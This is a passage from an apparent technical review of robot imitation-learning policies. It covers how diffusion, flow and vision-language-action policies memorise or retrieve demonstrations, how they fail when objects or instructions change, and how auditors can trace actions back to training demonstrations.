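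In a later workshop version, He and colleagues added an analysis of two simulated benchmarks. The revised conference paper, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, also compares three kinds of policy on the same data. The diffusion policy again memorised its demonstrations and was surprisingly robust to unfamiliar images. Action Chunking with Transformers, a neural policy that predicts a sequence of actions without the denoising loop, blended recorded actions but performed badly on unfamiliar images. GR00T, a large pre-trained policy, blended actions and was robust. Using few demonstrations is therefore not enough to make a neural policy copy them, and an auditor can't assume that a result for one architecture holds for another.

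### Why these policies succeed at precise tasks

He and colleagues also proposed that diffusion policies work so well because they memorise, and they built an explicit lookup policy that performed about as well on the cup task. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, based on 28 simulated benchmarks. It studies flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies. In a flow policy, the network learns the direction from noise to a recorded action and follows it in small steps, nine in most of the paper's tests.

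Earlier comparisons had often given the generative policy a better network than the regression policy. Pan and colleagues used the same architectures for both, and turned each flow network into a regression network by setting its noise and time inputs to zero. The two kinds of policy performed about equally on most benchmarks. Flow was more than 5% better on only a few, mainly tasks that require precision, such as Tool-Hang, where a robot arm assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it.

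Pan and colleagues found little sign that generative policies choose between several valid actions, although this ability is a common explanation for the remaining gap. In Push-T, when the agent could go round either side of the block, every sampled path went to the same side. On Tool-Hang, replacing one sampled action with the mean of 64 reduced success only from 80% to 76%. Averaging would have reduced success far more if the samples had been split between incompatible movements.

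What helped was computing the action in several passes, provided that training supplied a target for each pass and added noise. To isolate this, the researchers built a policy with only two passes. The first predicts an action from the observation. The second receives the observation and 0.9 times that prediction, and predicts the action again. During training, the second pass starts from

0.9 · a + 0.1 · z,

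where a is the recorded action and z is random noise, so the network learns to improve a slightly wrong proposal. The table shows success on Tool-Hang with measured positions and one of the architectures, averaged over three training runs and five saved versions of each.

| Policy | Noise in training | Passes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | No | 1 | 46% |
| Regression with noise | Yes | 1 | 54% |
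| Two passes without noise | No | 2 | 33% |
| Two passes with noise | Yes | 2 | 74% |
| Flow policy | Yes | 9 | 66% |

Stopping the 74% policy after its first pass reduced its success rate to 50%, which supports the view that the second pass corrects the action. The result doesn't show what the action is corrected towards, because a network that refined every proposal towards the nearest recorded sequence would also benefit from a second pass.

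### Copying a neighbour and staying in its span

To find out what the extra passes do, Pan and colleagues measured a property they call manifold adherence. They disturbed the expert's actions in the simulator to reach states slightly off the demonstrated path, and found the k training states nearest to each one. If the columns of a matrix A are the actions recorded at those states, the error of a predicted action a is

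min over c of ‖a − Ac‖.

This error is the distance from a to the span of the neighbours' actions, which is the set of all weighted sums of those actions, with any numbers as weights. Only the flow policy and the two-pass policy had low errors, although all the variants predicted held-out expert actions about equally well. The measurements cover 32 states of Tool-Hang. Pan and colleagues say they know of no mechanism that would explain the difference.

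Staying in the span is a much weaker condition than copying. For example, two neighbouring demonstrations might contain the three-step sequences P = (2, 0, 1) and Q = (0, 2, 1), in centimetres.

| Output | How it relates to P and Q | Similarity score | Distance from the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | Copy of P | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Average of P and Q | 0.5 | 0 |
| (6, −4, 1) | 3P − 2Q | −1 | 0 |
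| (1, 1, 2) | No combination of P and Q | 0.25 | 0.82 |

The first three outputs score equally well on manifold adherence, although the third contains moves two to three times larger than any in the recordings. The average lies in both the span and the convex hull, while the third output lies far outside the hull. A policy can therefore have a low error whether it copies, averages or extrapolates far beyond its demonstrations, so Pan and colleagues' measurements neither confirm nor contradict the cup experiments.

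In Appendix F, Pan and colleagues accept that a lookup table might explain success on simple tasks, such as moving a can, but not on precise ones. They tested this on Tool-Hang with an explicit retrieval policy that used VINN's weighted average over the five nearest neighbours. It succeeded in 0% of trials when it retrieved one action at a time, 4% with sequences of 8 actions, 12% with 16 and 2% with 32. On the same task, flow policies averaged 78% and regression policies 58%.

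This is good evidence that simple retrieval cannot do the task, but much weaker evidence about what the flow network does. The retrieval policy averaged five sequences, whereas He and colleagues claim that the diffusion policy copies one. It also chose neighbours with a fixed distance measure, and a network could learn a far better rule for choosing among the same recordings. The appendix does not compare the flow policy's outputs with individual demonstrations, which the similarity score does. Pan and colleagues conclude from the failure that the correct actions do not lie in the span of the recorded ones, but VINN's weights are positive and add up to one, so the test covered only a small part of that span.

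*Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) gives some support to the proposed division between simple and precise tasks. Its full policy, which combines lookup with a trained correction, succeeded in 99.0% of trials at moving a can and 83.7% at fitting a square nut on a peg. The correction contributed 6.2 percentage points on the can task and 23.9 on the nut task, so weighted lookup alone achieved about 93% and 60%. Recorded actions were nearly sufficient for the can but not for the nut. A diffusion policy that succeeds at the nut task may be making similar corrections, or may just be choosing better recordings.

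### What changes with more data

Chia and colleagues tested for copying in a synthetic task where it was easy to recognise. Each observation and action consisted of 16 numbers. One number in the observation determined four valid ranges for the first number in the action, and the other 15 numbers in the action were random. An output could therefore closely match a training action in all 16 numbers only if the policy had copied it.

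With 1,000 training pairs, a large share of the diffusion policy's outputs were near copies of training actions, while new actions from the demonstrator almost never came that close to one. With 100,000 pairs, near copies almost disappeared and the outputs closely matched the demonstrator's range of behaviour. These results support He and colleagues' claim about small datasets, but also show that the method does not always copy. The task exaggerates the need to memorise, though, because 15 of the 16 action numbers had no relation to the observation. A real demonstrator's movements vary more regularly with the scene, so a network has more of a pattern to learn.

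The 1,000-pair policy also copied recorded actions less often as the observations became less like the training data, though it still gave nearly the same action every time for a given observation. The cup experiments, by contrast, found near-perfect copying even on animal pictures, which were far from the demonstrations. The two studies used very different inputs, and neither result reliably predicts how an untested policy will behave.

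Research on image generation describes the change from copying to generalising in more detail. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), doubling the training set from 512 to 1,024 images raised the share of novel outputs from 34% to 100% for a smaller network and from 17% to 84% for a larger one. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), which used photographs, also found that larger networks kept memorising up to larger training set sizes. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) predicted the network size at which memorising takes over by comparing the training error of an ideal memorising model with that of an ideal generalising one.

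An engineer cannot apply these thresholds to a robot by counting recorded frames, because two 16-action sequences that start one step apart share 15 actions.

The length of training also matters. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that large diffusion models first learn general patterns and only later start to memorise. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, prove that a roughly trained model can learn the shape on which the data lie without reproducing individual samples. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), the time before memorising starts grows, in theory, in proportion to the size of the dataset. If memorising started after 10,000 updates with 100 demonstrations, it would start after about 100,000 updates with 1,000 demonstrations.

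These results suggest stopping training early, but He and colleagues' one test of this was discouraging. They trained on two thirds of their data, and the error on the remaining third was lowest after about 650 steps. At that point, the network still could not reproduce its training actions, and they concluded that a diffusion policy has to overfit to be useful. However, they did not report how the robot performed with that network, and held-out error can be a poor guide to performance. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests on Tool-Hang, using nine passes instead of one raised a flow policy's success rate from 6% to 68%, while its held-out error barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089.

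### Familiar actions in an uncertain order

If a diffusion policy replays its demonstrations, its individual sequences are more predictable than one would expect from its architecture, because each is a movement that a person made and that an engineer can review in advance. These movements form a narrower set than the convex hull that limits VINN's averages. But VINN's limit follows from its retrieval formula, whereas the diffusion policy's limit has been observed in particular trained networks and could change with more data or another training run.

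A run made up of familiar sequences can still be unfamiliar as a whole, because the policy computes a new sequence every few steps. If a run consists of ten sequences and the policy might follow either of two demonstrations each time, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible runs. A familiar movement may also be wrong for the scene. The two incorrect choices among the seven altered cup scenes would have sent the gripper along a path that was right for a cup in a different place.

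It is harder to predict which sequence the policy will choose. Pan and colleagues measured how strongly small disturbances changed a policy's actions at states where the demonstrated actions were most ambiguous. For the flow policy, the effect was about nine times as large in a kitchen task, where the demonstrators did the steps in different orders, as it was in Tool-Hang. The comparison is rough because each task has its own scale, but it suggests that a slight change in the scene can switch the policy from one recorded behaviour to another. Regression networks were at least as sensitive, so the problem isn't specific to diffusion.

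Retrieval policies also switch between recordings, and their encoders can be just as hard to interpret, but an engineer can see how close the second-nearest recording was. A diffusion policy provides no such measure, and sampling it repeatedly on the same image may not provide one either. In a simulated truck-unloading task, Chia and colleagues sampled ten action sequences at a state where the demonstrator had four possible grasps. With standard training data, all ten approached the same grasp. When the training data included several of the demonstrator's choices at each recorded state, the ten sequences covered three of the four grasps. Repeated samples can therefore agree on a wrong action simply because the demonstrations recorded only one choice per image.

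## How vision-language-action policies fail when the required action changes

The diffusion policies in the cup and Tool-Hang experiments each learned a single task, so the scene alone determined the right movement. A vision-language-action policy also takes a written instruction, and the right action depends on both the instruction and the scene.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, a September preprint, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how two large policies, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7, handle changes to either one. Both had been fine-tuned (trained further) on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. LIBERO has four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, with ten tasks each. Its tests repeat the training tasks with tiny shifts in object positions, and many policies score above 90%. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu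 and colleagues (2025) built a harder version that changes the objects, their positions, the instruction or the task.

### Success when the old action still works and when it does not

Chen and colleagues sorted the LIBERO-PRO tests by whether the demonstrated action remains correct. The robot can repeat what it learned if the instruction is reworded or an object has a new colour, but it must act differently if two objects swap places or the instruction names a new target. The table gives the average success rate over the four suites, with the lowest and highest suite rates in brackets. Each policy had 500 rollouts per suite for each kind of change.

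| Change | Old action still valid? | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 96% (92–99) | 93% (89–96) |
| Reworded instruction | Yes | 96% (91–99) | 92% (88–98) |
| New object appearance | Usually | 87% (67–98) | 77% (55–93) |
| Swapped positions | No | 27% (9–47) | 1% (0–2) |
| New target or goal | No | 26% (11–53) | 20% (9–51) |

Averaging the four kinds of change would give π0.5 a robustness score of 59%, which describes none of them.

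Zhou and colleagues reported that success fell to 0.0% under their changes, which they attributed to rote memorisation. However, their published test code had a fault, which the maintainers have acknowledged. In the reworded and new-target tests, the policy received the original instruction while the simulator scored the new task. A policy that followed its instruction correctly would therefore have failed the new-target test. Chen and colleagues corrected the fault before running their own tests. To check that the new tasks were possible, they wrote a program that was given the true object positions. It succeeded in 90 of 100 trials on the Object suite's new-target test, where π0.5 succeeded 11% of the time.

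The fault did not affect the position tests, because their instructions stay the same. On the Goal suite, π0.5 scored 38% in Zhou and colleagues' position test and 34% in Chen and colleagues' version. Zhou and colleagues also found that nonsense instructions such as "xxx" barely changed a policy's movements, but it is unclear whether that test used the faulty code.

### Familiar tasks in place of the requested one

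Chen and colleagues ran π0.5 on 381 altered tasks to find out what the robot does when it fails. An annotator compared each rollout with the original task, the requested task and the other demonstrated tasks.

| What the robot did | Rollouts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The original task, or close to it | 200 | 52.5% |
| Another demonstrated task | 59 | 15.5% |
| A mixture of task segments | 5 | 1.3% |
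| The requested task, or close to it | 101 | 26.5% |
| No coherent movement | 16 | 4.2% |

In 69% of the rollouts, the robot followed a familiar behaviour. That share depends on which changes the researchers chose. In 90 of the rollouts, the familiar behaviour could still have been correct, because the target had moved only 10 cm or the instruction described its location differently. Excluding those 90 rollouts, the share rises to 87%.

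When a Spatial instruction named a new destination, the robot went to the old one in all 30 rollouts. When several parts of a Goal instruction changed at once, it carried out a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30. A policy that ignored language would have kept doing the original task, so the wording affected what the robot did in those 21 rollouts.

A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the rollouts. The two annotators agreed 91% of the time on whether the behaviour was familiar (Cohen's kappa 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) and on 74% of the more detailed labels. An automatic comparison with recorded movements matched the human label in 87 of 99 Goal rollouts. On the same 381 tasks, GR00T-N1.7 followed a familiar behaviour in 73% of rollouts, met or nearly met the new requirement in 14%, and moved incoherently in 13%.

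The small diffusion policy in the cup experiments replayed recorded sequences almost exactly, but π0.5 adjusts familiar movements to the scene. When the researchers moved the target object by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts. When they swapped the target with another object but kept the instruction the same, the arm usually reached for the object now in the target's old place. In all nine rollouts that combined the two changes, the arm reached for the wrong object and adjusted accurately to its shifted position.

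Suppose the instruction is "pick up the soup" and the soup always stood on the left in the demonstrations. Someone then moves the soup elsewhere and puts a can of sauce on the left, 10 cm behind the soup's old position. A robot that replayed fixed coordinates would close its gripper on empty space, but one with this mixed failure would pick up the sauce. An auditor who checked only that the policy responds to words and to images would miss the problem, because the policy responds to both.

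Chen and colleagues call such rollouts "retrieval-like", which describes their resemblance to demonstrations and is not a claim about the mechanism. Their simplified model is a lookup on the instruction:

k(ℓ) = arg min over j of d(f(ℓ), f(ℓⱼ)).

Here f turns an instruction into a list of numbers, d measures the distance between two such lists, and k picks the demonstrated instruction ℓⱼ nearest to the new one, ℓ. Under this model, a reworded instruction leads to the same, correct movement. After a swap, the nearest instruction is unchanged, but its movement is now wrong. With a new target, the nearest instruction may stay the same or switch to one from another demonstrated task, and both kinds of error occurred. The real policy's internal state also depends on the image, and a different mechanism could produce the same pattern.

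### Reading and replacing the internal state

In π0.5, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network generates the movement from that model's internal state. Chen and colleagues tested whether that state already reflects the wrong task.

They took 45 Goal rollouts in which the robot had carried out another demonstrated task. Keeping the image fixed, they computed the internal state for the altered instruction and for each of the ten demonstrated instructions, then ranked the ten by similarity to the altered one. The task the robot had carried out ranked first in 34 of the 45 cases. Guessing would get four or five right, and comparing only the text of the instructions got 22. The state therefore seems to contain more than word overlap, although the text method only weighted matching words, and a method that compared meanings might have done better.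 When the states compared came from different scenes, the number fell to 7, so this readout needs a matching image.

A readout can't show that the state causes the movement, so Chen and colleagues also replaced the state while the robot was running. They ran four rollouts for each of 50 pairs of tasks from the Object suite. The scene and instruction came from one task, but at every step the movement network received the internal state from the start of the other task. The arm ended closer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, but in none of the 200 controls that received the original task's state. With GR00T-N1.7, it did so in 121 of 200 rollouts, and again in none of the controls.

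The four rollouts in each pair nearly always agreed. With π0.5, all four changed direction in 25 pairs and none did in 21, so the evidence is closer to 50 independent cases than to 200. The replacement state also included the other task's opening image, so the test cannot separate the instruction's effect from the image's. No robot completed the other task, possibly because the replaced state never updated as the arm moved.

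The researchers kept the image fixed and, for a single prediction, inserted an internal state produced with a different task's instruction. The predicted action shifted more in the direction of that task's expert movement than in the directions of other tasks' expert movements, with average cosines of 0.44 and 0.18, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This supports a causal role for the instruction, but it shows only a change of direction in one predicted sequence.

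### Why narrow demonstrations permit the failure

Suppose every demonstration of "pick up the soup" has the soup on the left, and every demonstration of "pick up the sauce" has the sauce on the right. A policy could learn to find the named can, or it could learn to take whatever is on the left when it reads "soup" and whatever is on the right when it reads "sauce". Both rules fit every demonstration, so the only way to tell which one the policy has learned is to swap the cans and test it again.

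The same ambiguity appears in the mathematics of training. Both are flow policies, and their ideal network output is

E[a − a₀ | aₜ, t, s, ℓ].

This is the average direction from the starting noise a₀ to the recorded action a, given the partly formed action aₜ, the stage t, the scene s and the instruction ℓ. If ℓ almost determines a in the demonstrations, leaving out s barely changes the average. A network can then reach a low training error without learning how the action should depend on the scene.

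More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original data. Between the smallest and largest sets, success after a swap rose from 54% to 55% on Spatial and fell from 40% to 24% on Object. These are single training runs, so the fall may be partly noise, but every result for swaps and new targets stayed at least 34 points below success on the unchanged tasks. Further training by reinforcement learning on the original scenes changed these results by less than four points.

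*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many separate projects. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection. Such failures can therefore occur without narrow fine-tuning on LIBERO.

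Xing and colleagues measure how strongly an irrelevant feature, such as the camera viewpoint, is tied to a relevant one, such as the object's position. If two equally large sets of recordings share neither viewpoints nor positions, the normalised mutual information is

4/(C + 4),

where C is the total variety within the sets, in bits. With one viewpoint and one position per set, C is 0 and the result is 1, the strongest possible link. With four equally common viewpoints and four positions per set, C is 8 and the result falls to one third. But the viewpoint still reveals with certainty which set a recording came from. To remove the shortcut completely, the two sets need to overlap.

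They tested the effect of overlap on a real arm by fine-tuning π0, an earlier version of π0.5, on one task filmed from one viewpoint and another task filmed from a second. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded in only 20% of trials and often performed the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75%. More variety can also lower success. In a simulated test, training another policy with ten viewpoints that each appeared with only one task reduced its success to zero on new combinations of task and viewpoint.

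### Training on paired counterexamples

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, Equivariant Counterfactual Training, which adds demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different action because the scene is different. For LIBERO, they mirrored or shifted a recorded scene and transformed the gripper's path to match. They replayed the new path in the simulator and kept only successful runs. They also tried training on each original and its counterpart together, so that both contributed to the same weight update.

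The table shows success after a position swap, averaged over three training runs. Every run kept the vision-language model's language component frozen, so the baseline differs from the official π0.5 above.

| Suite | Original data | Counterexamples added | Counterexamples trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Object | 38.3% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| Goal | 41.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% |
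| Long | 12.7% | 29.5% | 34.7% |

The mean rose from 36% to 59%, and the added data account for 20 of those 23 points. None of the added layouts reproduced a test layout. Despite this gain, success after a swap remained far below success on the unchanged tasks.

Success with new targets rose less, from 21% to 28%, and did not improve on Spatial. The mirrored scenes had changed where destinations were, and when given a new destination, the robot now wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 rollouts, compared with 29 of 30 for the official π0.5. But every Spatial instruction names the same black bowl, and when the researchers named a different object, both policies still picked up the bowl. An engineer can anticipate failures when an instruction changes a word that never varied in the demonstrations, because the policy did not need to learn what that word refers to.

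An early version of the remedy, which mirrored the Object scenes front to back, cut success on the unchanged tasks from 94% to 24%. The mirroring changed the required action but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the training data paired nearly identical images with incompatible actions, as with the post that the expert passes on either side. Mirroring left to right made the scenes easier to tell apart and kept success on the unchanged tasks at 93%. But swap success was still only 1% in that single-suite test, so visible differences alone were not enough.

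Chen and colleagues compared three policies on a real robot arm, each trained on 400 demonstrations. One saw every object in a single layout. The other two saw four layouts, with a quarter as many demonstrations per object in each, and one of these also trained in pairs. With objects in new positions, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, the policy with varied layouts alone in 30, and the one that also trained in pairs in 35. Varying the layout made a very large difference, but the gap between 30 and 35 could easily be chance. In the original layout, the single-layout policy succeeded in all 40 trials and the other two in 37 each. All the trials were simple pick-and-place tasks.

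In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the original demonstrations include the same instructions in different scenes. Training on pairs of these demonstrations, without adding any, raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, though each method was trained only once.

### Evidence from other benchmarks

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, also found that policies performed familiar tasks instead of the requested ones, but they attribute this to the images. Given new instructions in LIBERO scenes, π0.5 completed the requested task in 13% of rollouts and the task it had learned for that scene in 61%. With no instruction, it still succeeded in 52% of the ordinary LIBERO tasks. Removing the object used in the learned task raised π0.5's success on new spatial instructions from 24% to 54%.

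The two explanations are compatible. In most LIBERO suites, the scene identifies the task, so a policy can rely on the image. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, and π0.5's success rate on them fell to 10% without an instruction, about what it would get by always doing the same task. Chen and colleagues saw policies switch to another demonstrated task mostly in that suite. A policy may use either shortcut, and the training data seem to determine which one works.

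The choice of remedy depends on why the policy fails. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction and another without it, then amplify the difference. This raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13% to at most 22%. The method needs no new demonstrations, but amplifying the instruction's influence is unlikely to help if the instruction already points to the wrong familiar task.

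Policies can also fail when the correct action stays the same, which does not fit Chen and colleagues' division. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. Moving the external camera reduced π0's success from 94% to 16%, although the correct movement was the same. Chen and colleagues tested only new wording and new object appearance as harmless changes, so their results do not show that policies withstand every change that leaves the old action valid.

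Fei and colleagues then trained a policy on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% when the camera was moved, but only from 22% to 30% when the arm started in a different pose. Newer policies do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall success on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, and 96.2% with changed starting poses. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects were still difficult for its policy.

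The language changes in LIBERO-Plus only reword the task, so a high score does not show that a policy can choose a different action when the instruction requires one. In a separate test, Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

### Policies trained on broader data

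The strongest claims of generalisation come from Physical Intelligence. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with about five billion parameters, trained on data from many robots, videos of people, and failed attempts as well as good demonstrations. Its training prompts include the quality and speed of each recording and sometimes an image of the next intended state. The researchers report that the policy follows varied instructions in kitchens absent from the training data. They also report that it folded a T-shirt on a robot for which it had no laundry training data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempt with that robot.

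These are the developer's own results, and some involved human help. For example, a person could talk the robot through each step of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers could then use those instructions to train a higher-level policy that issues the steps itself. The robot still has to combine familiar skills in a new way, but a person first worked out the order of the steps.

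Ai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier policies often struggled even with instructions from their training data. In June 2026, *APT* still described the problem of following unfamiliar instructions and new combinations of tasks as largely unresolved. It attributes this to training data in which many images share one instruction, an explanation close to Chen and colleagues'.

The results for π0.7 do not contradict those for π0.5, because Chen and colleagues tested policies only after fine-tuning them on narrow sets of tasks. Broader data may include cases, missing from those sets, in which the same instruction requires different actions. A direct test would be to swap the objects in front of π0.7 before any fine-tuning, and again after fine-tuning it on a single layout.

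## What an auditor can trace and check

Swapping the objects in front of a robot can show that its policy fails, but not which recordings caused the failure or whether removing them would help. An auditor has four questions, and how well they can be answered depends on the type of policy.

| Question | Retrieval policy | Hybrid policy | Parametric policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which demonstrations produced this action? | An exact list with weights | An exact list of what the policy retrieved, but often a network between the list and the action | Estimated influence scores |
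| Why those demonstrations? | They had the smallest distances, which depend on the encoder | The same, plus the effect of the network | Partial clues from internal features |
| What would change without one of them? | An exact recalculation for one step | Exact for the memory, estimated for the network | Retraining or an estimate |
| What will the policy do in an untried situation? | Unknown after the first step, but within a limited range of actions | Unknown after the first step, usually without that limit | Unknown after the first step |

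### Deleting a recording from memory

In the three-frame example, the stored moves were +2, +1 and −3 cm, and the weighted average was +0.70 cm. To find out what the robot would have done without frame A, the nearest one, an auditor removes it and rescales the other two weights so that they add up to one. Frame B then has a weight of 0.62 and frame C has 0.38, and the action is

0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × (−3) = −0.51 cm.

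The robot would have moved left instead of right. In general, if the action is a and neighbour i has weight wᵢ and stored move aᵢ, deleting that neighbour changes the action by

wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ) · (a − aᵢ).

| Deleted frame | Its contribution | Action without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.96 | −0.51 | −1.21 |
| B | +0.32 | +0.55 | −0.14 |
| C | −0.59 | +1.60 | +0.90 |

A frame's contribution is a poor predictor of how much the action changes when that frame is deleted. Frame B contributes +0.32 cm, but deleting it lowers the action by only 0.14 cm because B's move is close to the average. The effects of deleting individual frames also can't be added together. Adding the separate effects of deleting A and C predicts an action of +0.39 cm, but deleting both leaves only B, so the robot moves +1 cm. The auditor has to recalculate the action for each combination of deleted frames, which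 takes almost no computing time.

When the memory holds thousands of frames and an auditor deletes the nearest one, the policy usually retrieves the next nearest, which is often a near-identical image from a fraction of a second earlier in the same recording. An auditor who wants to know whether a demonstration mattered should therefore delete all of its frames at once.

The recalculation is exact only if the encoder stays the same. Pari and colleagues tuned VINN's encoder on images from the demonstrations, so a deleted recording still affects the distances between the remaining frames. To find out what the robot would have done if nobody had made the recording, an engineer would have to retrain the encoder without it and recompute every embedding. An encoder trained only on outside images avoids this problem, but VINN failed to open any doors when it used one.

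### Where the trace ends

Pari and colleagues print several camera images beside the frames the policy retrieved for them, with arrows showing the recorded moves. The policy chose those frames because their embeddings were nearest, and they look similar to the camera images. A person looking at such a display could catch an obviously bad match.

An auditor could not tell which part of the image produced a nearest-neighbour match. Two kitchen photographs may share a handle, a worktop and a wall colour, and the encoder may have responded to any of them. To narrow this down, the auditor can cover the handle, encode the image again and check whether the neighbours change. But this is an experiment on the neural encoder, and an auditor could test a parametric policy in the same way by checking whether its action changes.

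RE4 matches on quantities that a person can measure, such as the positions and rotations of the object and the gripper. An auditor can check an estimated position with a ruler, but can't check an embedding that way. Chawla and Shome also list the demonstrations that RE4 retrieved during one simulated run of the nut task, which were numbers 45, 122 and 68, in that order.

Chawla and Shome call their method "exactly interpretable", which is fair for the retrieval and the geometry, but neural networks supply the object's position in most of the camera-based tests. For the real mug, the system built a three-dimensional model from a single view, using a diffusion model to generate the sides the camera had not seen. If a generated side is wrong, RE4 may retrieve an unsuitable demonstration, and the log of retrieved demonstrations won't contain the reason.

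An auditor can fully understand one step and still know little about the whole run. With 20 neighbours per step and 150 steps, the log has 3,000 entries. Deleting frame A also shifts the arm by 1.2 cm, which changes the next camera image, so the policy may retrieve different frames from then on. An auditor can calculate how the deletion changes the first action, but has to rerun the robot or a simulator to find out how it affects the task.

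An auditor can photograph a proposed scene and compute the first action of a nearest-neighbour or neural policy without moving the robot, although a diffusion policy needs several samples. The photograph is not enough to forecast the second action, which depends on what the first one does to the scene. Retrieval adds a guarantee that each action stays within the range of the stored moves, if the policy copies or averages them.

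The larger the memory, the harder it is for a person to review all of it in advance. MT3's 1,000 demonstrations took 17 hours to record, so one person could watch them all in a few working days. Watching the million or more recordings in Open X-Embodiment would take about 116 days without a break, assuming ten seconds each. A computer can still find the nearest neighbours in such a collection, but a faulty recording may go unnoticed until the robot copies it.

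In a hybrid, the retrieved demonstrations may explain less of the action. In REGENT, the copied action makes up 82% of the output when the scaled distance to the nearest recorded state is 0.02, but only 14% when it is 0.2. An auditor can log that share at every step. DARP has no such share to log, and removing the neighbours' actions from its input had only a modest effect, so the retrieved actions do not reliably show where its action came from. Deleting a demonstration from a hybrid's memory also does not remove its effect on the network's weights.

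### Estimating a demonstration's influence on a network

For a parametric policy, the direct way to find a demonstration's effect is to remove that demonstration from the training data, retrain the network and compare the two policies. Doing this for each of 200 demonstrations takes 200 extra training runs, and random differences between runs may hide the effect of a single demonstration. Data attribution methods are meant to estimate the effect without all the retraining.

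One such method, the influence function, starts from a smaller change. It estimates how a result r, such as the probability of an action, would change if training gave one recording slightly more weight:

influence = −∇r · M⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

Here ∇ℓ measures how the recording's training error changes with the network's weights, M measures how strongly the full set of recordings constrains those weights, and ∇r measures how the result changes with the weights. To estimate the effect of removing one of n recordings, the engineer multiplies the influence by −1/n.

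The three-frame example shows how inaccurate this approximation can be. If frame i gets slightly more weight, the average changes at a rate of wᵢ(aᵢ − a). Using that rate to estimate the effect of removing frame A completely gives a change of −0.63 cm and an action of +0.07 cm. The true action without A is −0.51 cm, so the estimate gets the direction of movement wrong. The error is large because A has almost half of the weight. One recording among hundreds usually has a much smaller share, so the approximation is better, but the error becomes large again when an engineer removes a large part of the dataset.

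Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, extended influence functions from single predictions to the success of whole robot runs. They first run the trained policy and label each rollout R = +1 for success or R = −1 for failure. For every action in a rollout, they estimate how much each recorded step made that action more likely. A demonstration's score is then the average over rollouts of

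(R/H) · Σ Σ I(rollout step, recorded step),

where I is the estimated effect and H is the number of steps. A demonstration scores well if it encouraged the actions in successful runs and badly if it encouraged the actions in failed ones.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a well-defined minimum of the error, which may not be true for large networks. Agia and colleagues also replace M with an approximation that takes less computing, and estimate the average from 100 simulated or 25 real rollouts. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on two tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder one. Scoring a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy.

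The researchers removed low-scoring demonstrations, or added high-scoring ones, and retrained a diffusion policy. In one task, a real arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which the camera could not detect and which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed, so the sliding demonstrations should score worst. Policies retrained on the selected data picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84–88% of trials.

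In another task, the policy had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, a white background appeared more often with horizontal pulls. The original policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials against a white background, often pulling horizontally when it should not have. After the researchers used the scores to filter the demonstrations, success rose to 84%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.007 on Fisher's exact test), although the test does not account for variation between training runs.

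A rival method that looked for states associated with failure attributed the failures to the stacked book. Agia and colleagues' scores attributed them to the horizontal pulls recorded against a white background. This diagnosis is more useful because an engineer can fix the problem by rebalancing the data.

These results are good evidence that the scores can find harmful groups of demonstrations, but weaker evidence about single recordings, because a ranking can be right on average and wrong about many of its members. Removing one demonstration at a time and comparing the predicted change with the actual one would test this directly. The scores also depend on past rollouts. In the bin task, the method needed 25 failures with the altered bin before it could identify the sliding demonstrations, so it could not have provided a warning beforehand.

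The value of a demonstration also depends on the task. On a simulated lifting task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, while on the nut task removing almost any demonstration hurt performance. Human quality ratings were an imperfect guide to a demonstration's value, since policies trained on the data that Agia and colleagues selected matched or beat policies trained on higher-rated data.

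Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, use a more explicit model of the relation between data and performance. They assign each training example z a score τ(z) and predict the performance of a policy trained on any subset of the data by adding up the scores:

predicted performance = Σ τ(z).

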